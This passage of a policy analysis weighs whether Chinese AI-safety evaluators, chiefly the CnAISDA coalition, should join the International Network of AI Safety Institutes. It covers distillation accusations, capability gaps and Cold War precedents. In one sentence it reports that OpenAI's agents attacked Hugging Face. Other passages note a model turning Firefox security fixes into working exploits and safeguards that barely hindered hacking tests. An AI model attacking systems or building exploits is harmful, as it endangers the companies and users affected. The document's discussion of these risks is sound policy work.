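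No Chinese institution was the best partner for all three, so they recommended several. They recommended CAICT for evaluations and Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and international cooperation. For standards, they recommended TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards and much of China's technical guidance on AI safety. They also suggested BAAI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for cooperation.

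CnAISDA includes four of these five, if Tsinghua's membership covers its institute. The study therefore predicted the coalition's membership fairly well from public sources alone, which suggests that the founders brought together institutions already known for the work. The missing body, TC260, has the most influence over Chinese technical standards. Its absence is awkward because one of the Network's main purposes is to develop common testing practices.

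### CnAISDA in 2026

At the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop on testing advanced AI, safety standards and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the Network. It does not specify whether any of the foreign guests worked for an AI safety institute.

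Yao opened the meeting by describing Tsinghua's work on safety tests and automated evaluation. He named misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, another Tsinghua professor, spoke about safety tests. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating the maturity of safety work. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety institutes should play.

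The event's subject was more technical than the general discussions of AI governance at CnAISDA's launch. The announcement also put research on testing first among CnAISDA's plans, ahead of standards and international dialogue. But the speakers presented the work of their own institutions, and three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. The account comes from one of those co-hosts, which had reason to present the event as a success. The event is weak evidence that CnAISDA has gained any capacity of its own, though it is good evidence that CnAISDA can bring people together.

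Little else seems to have changed. CnAISDA still had the same eight members and described itself as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue. There is no clear public sign that it has acquired a director, a budget or new powers, but the last detailed report on its resources dates from October 2025, and it may have hired people since.

Observers in 2026 drew different conclusions from this. Graylin and colleagues argue that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because a network of specialised bodies was developing into a useful counterpart, but they acknowledge that China has not yet combined those bodies into a trusted, independent national evaluator. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October that China still had no central, specialised body for AI safety with a clear mandate, with responsibility split among several ministries and agencies.

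The two assessments are compatible. China has more institutions able to contribute to international work than it had in 2024, but none of them can make commitments for the whole country. That limit would matter more to a diplomat negotiating an agreement than to a scientist who wants to compare test results.

### Who would take China's seat

If the Network invited China to join, CnAISDA would be the obvious body to represent it. CnAISDA claims that role, a government official has confirmed its backing, and it already includes most of the institutions that foreign researchers would want to meet. The Network's members are also used to dealing with coalitions, such as those of Canada and France.

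The delegates would have to come from the association's members. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are the strongest candidates for a joint test. CAICT is easier to fit into a group of government bodies because it belongs to a ministry. The laboratory probably has greater technical skill, but it builds its own advanced models and would be testing those of its competitors. BAAI would be a poor choice for any exercise with American participants while it remains on the Entity List. For work on standards, China would need to involve TC260, which is outside the association.

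None of these bodies has shown that it can require Chinese companies to hand over unreleased models. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently began to require safety tests and protection against loss of control, so a promise of access would probably need approval from that agency or another regulator. This would seriously hinder sharing confidential models, but it would matter much less for the Network's usual joint tests, which have used public models that CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could run themselves.

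## The case for keeping Chinese government evaluators out

People who want to keep Chinese government evaluators out of the Network object mainly to the Chinese state, regardless of the evaluators' skill. Few of them have written about the Network itself. American officials and legislators have mostly argued about AI ties with China in general, and security analysts about stolen technology. The weakest part of the case is often the attempt to apply these arguments to a group that compares testing methods.

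### What evaluators might pass to the military

The argument from state control begins with the claim that no Chinese research body can refuse its government. CAICT belongs to a ministry. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps university research in line with national objectives even though universities look more independent.

The argument also assumes that the Chinese government wants civilian knowledge for its armed forces. Analysts usually point to "military-civil fusion". The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley, defines this as a Chinese Communist Party strategy to mobilise non-military resources and expertise for military use.

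Finally, the case for exclusion depends on evaluators learning something that an army or intelligence service could use. This is plausible for some tests, since a person who can bring out a model's full hacking ability knows something useful to an attacker. If a Chinese evaluator passed such knowledge on, the other members would probably never find out, and they could not take it back.

A foreign institute's secrets could reach the Chinese government even if everyone in CnAISDA acted in good faith. Andrew Yao, for example, may sincerely fear advanced AI and still be unable to keep those secrets from his government.

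The best evidence for the argument is that the United States blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a CnAISDA member, by adding it to the Entity List in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BAAI was listed because it had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI anything that American export rules cover, including some foreign-made goods, and officials refuse applications by default.

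BAAI called the decision unjustified. It said that its research was open to everyone and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng's (2025) *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* in the state-run China Daily. It had released about 200 models, which users had downloaded more than 600 million times. In ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution", which is hard to reconcile with its government backing.

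Openness does not refute the American charge, because an institute can publish most of its models and still build others for the military. But the notice gives only a short reason and no examples. A committee of several departments makes these decisions by majority vote, on the standard of "reasonable cause to believe", so the listing shows what the US government concluded but not the evidence for it. The listing also concerns goods and military models, and the notice contains no accusation that BAAI misused anything it learned from foreign safety researchers.

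Senator Hawley drew the widest conclusion from the argument. He introduced his bill in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he warned that Americans were supplying China with "dollars and data that will ultimately be used against the United States". The bill would ban Americans from doing AI research, or exchanging research information, with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. A company or university that broke the ban could be fined $100 million, and an individual $1 million. The section setting out the offences has no exception for safety research.

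The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have stopped there. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) objects that it could damage American innovation and technical leadership. The bill would also damage American security in one respect. Its ban covers information coming from China as well as information going there, so American researchers could no longer ask a Chinese laboratory what it had found when testing a Chinese model.

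A House bill takes a narrower approach that bears more directly on the Network. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre's director could share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in a "foreign adversary". The exception covers China without naming it, because the bill takes its definition of the term from a defence procurement law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

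The exception would almost certainly apply to CnAISDA, which presents itself as an institute of this kind, but it may not apply to a professor or an ordinary university laboratory. If the bill became law and the Network then admitted China, the American centre would have no authority under this clause to share information with the Chinese member. Joint exercises would have to leave out one of the two countries unless the Americans found another legal basis for taking part.

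The argument from state control is weakest when it depends on evaluators learning something of military value. The Network has mostly tested public models and published its guidance, so the Chinese armed forces can already use both. The argument does support keeping Chinese bodies, universities as well as ministries, away from sensitive tests and unpublished elicitation methods, since the premise is that neither can refuse the state. It is a much weaker reason to avoid discussing topics such as how to grade a model's answers in Mandarin.

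### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The technique, called distillation, means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often use it on their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from using it on theirs.

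According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), China-based AI companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. They got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

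China denied the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States to stop making "false allegations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and of protecting a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. It also offered to discuss AI risks in talks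 between the two governments. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reported that the six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Both accounts have gaps. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and one confused date does not refute their other claims. The Chinese ministry did not address the alleged use of intermediaries and shared accounts. It complained instead that the geographic restrictions were unfair, which is closer to a justification for ignoring them than a denial that anyone did.

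The accusation is against six companies, none of which belongs to CnAISDA. Security analysts still see a connection, because they expect the state to obtain the copied abilities. A Just Security article argues that the American government must stop such abilities from reaching Chinese military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion. The three agencies likewise warned that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

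This is an indirect argument against Chinese evaluators. If the agencies are right, the companies got what they wanted through ordinary commercial access, and China's absence from the Network did not stop them. The accusation's claim about the government is more relevant. If Beijing knew that Chinese companies were breaking American terms of use and allowed it, foreign institutes would have less reason to trust a Chinese promise to keep test results from those companies. That is a good reason for caution with confidential material, though it has little bearing on material that is already public.

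### What developers would still hand over

The institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to agree to testing if they know the results will be shared more widely. A test report can reveal what a model does well and which of its safeguards failed, and both would interest a competitor. If developers withdrew, the British and American institutes could lose more than they gained from China's presence.

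American developers have their own reasons to worry about China. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying their models months before the three agencies did. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (The Straits Times). He probably would not want a Chinese state laboratory to have Anthropic's unpublished test results.

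Legislators also think developers need reassurance. Obernolte's bill would exempt the information they give to the American centre from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could not use it to regulate the developer, or publish it without the developer's consent. The centre could not demand anything from developers, so these protections would be much of what it could offer them in return for cooperating.

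No developer appears to have said publicly that it would stop cooperating if China joined the Network, so the argument is a prediction, though recent events make it more credible. Washington asked developers to withhold new models from the British in the autumn of 2026, and an American government that disliked Britain's cooperation with China could do so again.

The best reply is that membership gives no access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advise against giving even current members such access, partly because some may have weaker cybersecurity. Britain could therefore keep its agreements with developers separate from its work with China, as it presumably already does with most other members. The argument for exclusion is a reason not to share confidential results with any Chinese body, but not a reason to avoid testing public models together. Developers would still have to believe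 in the separation, and they could withdraw without giving a reason.

### What members would say in front of a Chinese delegation

Evaluators learn much from each other's failures, such as a test that missed a dangerous ability or a safeguard that broke under a simple trick. An institute that describes such a failure also reveals what it cannot yet detect. Members might well avoid discussing their failures with officials of a rival government in the room, which would make the meetings less useful to everyone.

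No prominent voice in the debate about the Network seems to argue publicly for keeping Chinese government evaluators out. Adan and colleagues come closest, suggesting that methods for evaluating national security risks may be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. They also note that members may not want to commit to discussing human rights with China.

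VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. He thought the modest results of the two governments' September 2026 summit might be near the most their relationship would allow. But he also thought dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build confidence.

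The argument assumes that the Network's discussions are frank now. Its ten members include governments with different security ties to one another, and the most sensitive exchanges probably take place between two or three of them. A chair can also hold some sessions without the Chinese delegation, as the British hosts did at Bletchley. This would only partly solve the problem, because the full meetings would become a formality if every useful conversation moved to smaller meetings.

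The concern about frankness applies to Chinese officials at meetings where members discuss their weaknesses. It could extend to a Chinese academic if the other participants expected that person to report to Beijing. It does not apply to exchanging published methods, because nobody has to admit a weakness to do that.

### The standing that a seat would give

One objection is that the Chinese government, which relies on AI for censorship and surveillance, would gain legitimacy by joining democracies in a group devoted to making AI trustworthy. It could then present its methods of control as one approach to AI safety among several. Gina Raimondo's preference for like-minded countries reflects a similar view, and Britain met strong opposition when it invited China to Bletchley.

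The objection is stronger for evaluators than for most Chinese scientists. Singer and colleagues report that tests by CnAISDA's members range from dangerous chemistry to outputs that China considers harmful to its national image. China's representatives could therefore include people from institutions that help the government control models' outputs. Critics also think this control is growing. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a report claiming that Chinese models' "ideological alignment" with the party was deepening with every new release.

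Some American legislators want China to meet conditions before it can join such groups. Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would keep China out of international coalitions on AI standards unless it met certain trade conditions. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risks, says the US Trade Representative would first have to report that China was complying with its World Trade Organization commitments. Another report would then cover national security and human rights.

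The trade condition makes sense only if membership is a reward for good conduct in general, because it has nothing to do with censorship or a country's ability to test AI. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges legitimate security concerns about working with China, but warns that explicit exclusion could hinder cooperation on safety when the world needs it.

A seat in a technical group would probably not add much to China's standing. China signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States and Britain, and in September 2026 the United States agreed to an official dialogue with China on AI. Few governments that accepted those steps would change their opinion of China because CAICT had joined a group on measurement.

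A more serious danger is that Beijing could cite guidance it helped write as international approval of its political tests. The members could reduce that danger by limiting joint work with China to catastrophic risks and saying so publicly. Even if they could not, the objection would apply only to visible, official membership. The government gains little prestige when a Chinese scientist attends a workshop in a personal capacity, and none from a private exchange of test designs.

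## The case for bringing Chinese evaluators in

Few people argue publicly that China should become a full member of the Network. More argue that leaving China out has drawbacks, and that Western evaluators should work with Chinese ones in some form. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the Network's founding members as "unfortunately excluding China". Support for engagement also comes from outside the research community. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest risks.

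Some of the supporters' arguments require only regular conversation with Chinese evaluators, while others depend on those evaluators being able to change what Chinese companies do.

### Harm that crosses borders

An AI model can do harm far from where its developer is based. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, and co-author Singer point out in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) that someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network. If only American developers test for such abilities and restrict them, an attacker can use a Chinese model instead.

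The damage can also spread indirectly. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. Americans therefore have reason to care about the safety of systems in China even if no attack reaches the United States.

The danger comes from American AI as well as Chinese AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

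However, the United States and China may not act together even on dangers they share. Kevin Werbach, writing in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, also have military or intelligence value. He thinks neither country is likely to give up these capabilities. The argument from shared danger is therefore strongest for terrorism, crime and loss of control, where neither government gains from the harm.

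Joint testing would not remove the risk by itself either, because the Network's exercises are not binding. Even if Chinese evaluators took part in every exercise, Chinese companies could still release any model they liked. American testing has a similar gap, since The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not appear to cover open models.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

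Western governments have reason to worry about Chinese models now, because those models are not far behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

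In May 2026 Epoch AI published a different comparison, between open-weight models and closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. From January to late May, the best open models were on average four months behind. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better.

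This test was generous to open models, because one could count as level with an older leader despite a lower score if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons that the researchers ran to allow for uncertainty. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, which differs from the gap between China and the United States because some American companies publish their models' weights and some Chinese models are closed. The two comparisons also cover different periods, so the difference between seven months and four does not show that China is catching up. The two gaps are still related, because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored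 about 152 in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159.

Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four.

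A general index may also be a poor measure of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of recent Chinese open models on cyberattacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short tasks, but on a simulated attack on a company's network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

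The gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the skill being tested. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a popular front-end coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

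None of these figures measures how much a model helps with biological weapons or the risk of losing control of it. They also cannot predict the next gap. UK AISI cautioned that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Even so, the figures support the argument about shared risk. If the pattern continues, an ability that alarms evaluators in an American model could appear within about a year in a Chinese model that anyone can download. A model behind the frontier can also be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

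An opponent could use the same numbers to argue against inclusion, because American evaluators usually meet a new danger first, without Chinese help, and UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But preparation does not put safeguards on Chinese models, and UK AISI found that the models' existing safeguards barely hindered its tests. Somebody in China would have to persuade or compel the developers to strengthen them.

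### One set of tests or two

If the Network develops its testing methods without China, Chinese bodies may settle on different ones. Adan and colleagues argued that a broader Network would make this less likely, and called China the most notable absentee among countries close to the AI frontier. Common procedures would let institutes build on each other's work and help companies satisfy several governments. Without them, a developer might have to test a model twice, and the model could pass in Shanghai but fail in London only because the evaluators used different methods.

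The United States and China already test some of the same kinds of model separately. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper notes that a Chinese government-affiliated think tank had assessed 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, while CAISI was testing open models, including DeepSeek's. He thinks the two sides could coordinate such work even if they don't trust each other much.

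Separate standards probably impose only a modest burden for now. Leading American developers restrict access from China, so few of them have to satisfy Chinese regulators. The burden would fall more on Chinese companies that sell abroad, and on countries such as Kenya that belong to both the Network and the new Chinese-led organisation.

Chinese practice has also moved closer to Western practice without China joining the network. Chinese companies' 2024 safety commitments closely follow those from the Seoul summit, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has used UK AISI's evaluation software, as AI Frontiers reported. But China has no say in how members design such tools, and it may be less willing to adopt later methods that it did not help develop.

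Some supporters of contact do not think common standards matter much at this stage. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) considers it far more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely than to agree to do the same things, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks the two governments could keep different rules and still benefit from comparing how they test for dangerous abilities.

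### Seeing what the other side does

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that leaders with no information about the other country's tests will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. They will then have a reason to take fewer precautions at home.

He does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials said they took a risk "very seriously", the Americans could not simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether people have thought about a problem and tried to solve it. An evaluator who can explain why a test failed and what changed afterwards is more convincing than an official with a prepared statement.

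This kind of evidence shows what the participants understand, but not what a company does when a release is late. Contact could also confirm the fear it was meant to reduce. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Catherine Thorbecke cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. An American who learned this might well conclude that Chinese companies are careless. Thorbecke still favours more visibility, and accurate information about the problem would at least be a better basis for policy than a guess.

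Such conversations can also give away useful technology. Sheehan would accept a rival adopting a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The balance can be hard to judge. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but the same method can teach it Communist Party ideology. When the technical details are too risky to share, Sheehan would fall back on discussing general approaches to testing.

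### Contacts before an incident

During an emergency, officials may have only hours to decide whether an attack came from a government, a criminal or an AI agent that nobody was controlling. This would be easier if they already knew whom to call and what the other side meant by an "incident". MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the United States and China might commit to contacting each other outside scheduled talks in urgent cases. Singer (2026) argues against waiting for relations to improve, because "there will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy."

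The record of such contacts is discouraging. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two countries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel gives this example and warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. China also suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

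Scientists who know each other might keep talking when officials stop, but Chinese evaluators would probably need permission to answer. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident and how to describe a model's behaviour is a more dependable benefit, because it will make messages sent during a crisis easier to understand. Adan and colleagues list definitions of incidents among the information that institutes can share at very low risk.

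Evaluators would also make the official talks more useful. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged some safety knowledge while they aimed nuclear weapons at each other. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with coded locks that prevented anyone from arming them without authorisation. American officials described the general idea openly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would protect its own weapons similarly. They kept the designs secret because the details could have helped someone defeat the locks or learn how the weapons worked.

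The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of an accident that risked nuclear war. Neither had to adopt the other's safeguards or open its weapons to inspection. Sheehan proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

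In civilian nuclear power, the closest cooperation between the Soviet and Western blocs came after a disaster. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed weaknesses in its design, but the Soviet authorities did not properly inform operators of similar reactors. One of those reactors, at Chernobyl, exploded in 1986. Soviet scientists then gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account that seemed frank, but it put most of the blame on the operators and played down the faults in the design. In 1989 nuclear operators from both blocs founded an association whose members review each other's plants.

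The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A coded lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, but a method that brings out a model's hacking ability can also help hackers. Governments owned the weapons, but private companies build most frontier models. Reactor designs last for decades, while an AI test can be out of date within months.

China's position also differs from the Soviet Union's. Kimmel argues that China is reluctant to offer the transparency and restraint behind traditional arms control, and that it appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories held technical exchanges in the 1990s, on subjects such as securing nuclear material, but these ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. The Cold War is thus a fair precedent for sharing general safety ideas with a rival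 while keeping the details secret, but a poor one for admitting that rival to a common institution.

### Whether Chinese evaluators can influence Chinese developers

Sceptics object that none of this matters unless Chinese evaluators can change what Chinese companies do. CnAISDA has no authority over developers. By October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, although compliance elsewhere was uneven too.

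Supporters answer that influence need not come from CnAISDA itself. AI Frontiers points to the testing done by its members, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in 2025 published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Companies may consider such results even when they aren't required to. Sheehan also notes that China already requires developers to register and test models, under technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. A Chinese evaluator who learns a better test abroad could try to get it into those standards.

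This route is plausible, but there is little public evidence that a foreign test for catastrophic risk has yet changed a Chinese company's decision to release a model. That makes the objection serious for the argument about shared risk, which depends on safer Chinese models. It matters less for the argument about mutual visibility, because an evaluator with no authority can still explain what Chinese institutions test and what worries them. In an emergency, that evaluator could help foreigners interpret a model's behaviour, but only a regulator or the developer could order a shutdown.

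## What Chinese officials and experts ask for

Neither the Chinese government nor the scientists who speak for CnAISDA seem to have asked publicly for a seat in the Network. The scientists want safety institutes to share what they know about catastrophic risks, within a system centred on the United Nations. The government wants an equal say in the rules, an end to technology restrictions justified by national security, and more help for developing countries. Foreign institutes would find the scientists' requests much easier to work with.

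### The six proposals from Paris

At CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, its founders shared a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. The English version calls for:

1. a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the central platform for consultation and a "proactive role" for national safety institutes
2. cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime
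3. scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks
4. more sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and research between laboratories, companies and governments
5. international research networks, and expert panels to identify and assess risks
6. help for developing countries, including platforms for safety testing.

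Under the framework, governments would consult each other at the United Nations, while the institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. This would give the institutes a technical job and leave the politics to a forum where China already has a strong position. The founders also wanted the world to track the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. That is far more ambitious than anything the Network does, and they did not explain who would inspect the models or decide which were dangerous.

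A warning threshold is a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which somebody has to act. For example, governments might agree that a developer must alert them once a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. They would then need an agreed test for whether a model had reached that point. The need for such a test makes the call for thresholds a good argument for joint testing, although the founders did not propose joint tests of particular models.

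The word "thresholds" appears only in the English version. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems and includes red lines. The Chinese is more specific elsewhere, giving the expert panel the task of "testing and evaluation" (测试评估) where the English has only "assessment". These differences look more like loose translation than an attempt to promise foreigners something extra. Still, Concordia AI found that the Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024 also put less emphasis on thresholds than the Seoul commitments did, so foreign institutes should not assume that their Chinese counterparts have already accepted thresholds.

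### Fu Ying's case for shielding safety work

Fu Ying, the former vice minister who announced CnAISDA, made the political argument at another event in Paris. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, the centre she leads, she said most people in China worry about AI safety on two levels: the applications already in use and the technology's further development. She added geopolitical interference as a third.

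She reasoned that AI is advancing ever faster while relations between China and the United States get worse, so the two countries are closing down cooperation when they most need it. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the two countries worked together. But if countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand."

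In a newspaper article that week, Fu urged the leading AI powers to work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. American supporters of engagement want something similar.

It is less clear that Beijing would keep its side of such an arrangement. Fu blamed the bad atmosphere on American efforts to block Chinese technology, and said China wanted each country to respect the other's "core interests", a phrase Chinese officials regularly use about Taiwan. Safety work would need protection from suspensions like those of 2022 as well as from American export controls.

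Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu's centre, offered a more practical version in May 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he suggested that the two governments leave advanced chip exports to separate meetings and discuss, for example, how to manage AI's effect on society, such as on youth employment. That would be easy to talk about, but it is very different from the catastrophic risks in the Paris proposals.

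### The dispute over open models

Fu also defended open models, which many Chinese companies publish, in an exchange with another speaker in the session, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. She argued that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix weaknesses quickly. She was more worried by the complete secrecy around some large companies' models. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models but, according to her centre, agreed that openness made problems easier to find.

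However, a developer who finds a problem in a model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. This matters far more if the model can help someone make a biological weapon than if it gets some facts wrong.

Fu's position is also hard to reconcile with the founders' wish to stop dangerous models from spreading, since nobody can do that once the weights are public. An institute that took both ideas seriously would have to test the most capable open models before release, so it would have to start by asking Chinese developers for access.

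### The government's line

The Chinese government endorsed safety testing before any of the Network's institutes existed. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for systems to test and evaluate AI according to its level of risk. The government has since put more of its diplomatic effort into development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, with the support of more than 140 countries.

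At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people ignore. He compared safety to the brakes a driver needs to accelerate with confidence, and wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. Concordia AI notes that senior officials rarely use the term "gray rhino" for a specific risk, and that when they used it about finance, the government tended to take concrete action at the same time.

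Xi gave the most authoritative statement in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control", along with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always remain under human control. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, includes the passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging quotations.

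In the same speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others" (The Korea Times). *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes this as a clear rebuke of American policy. Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

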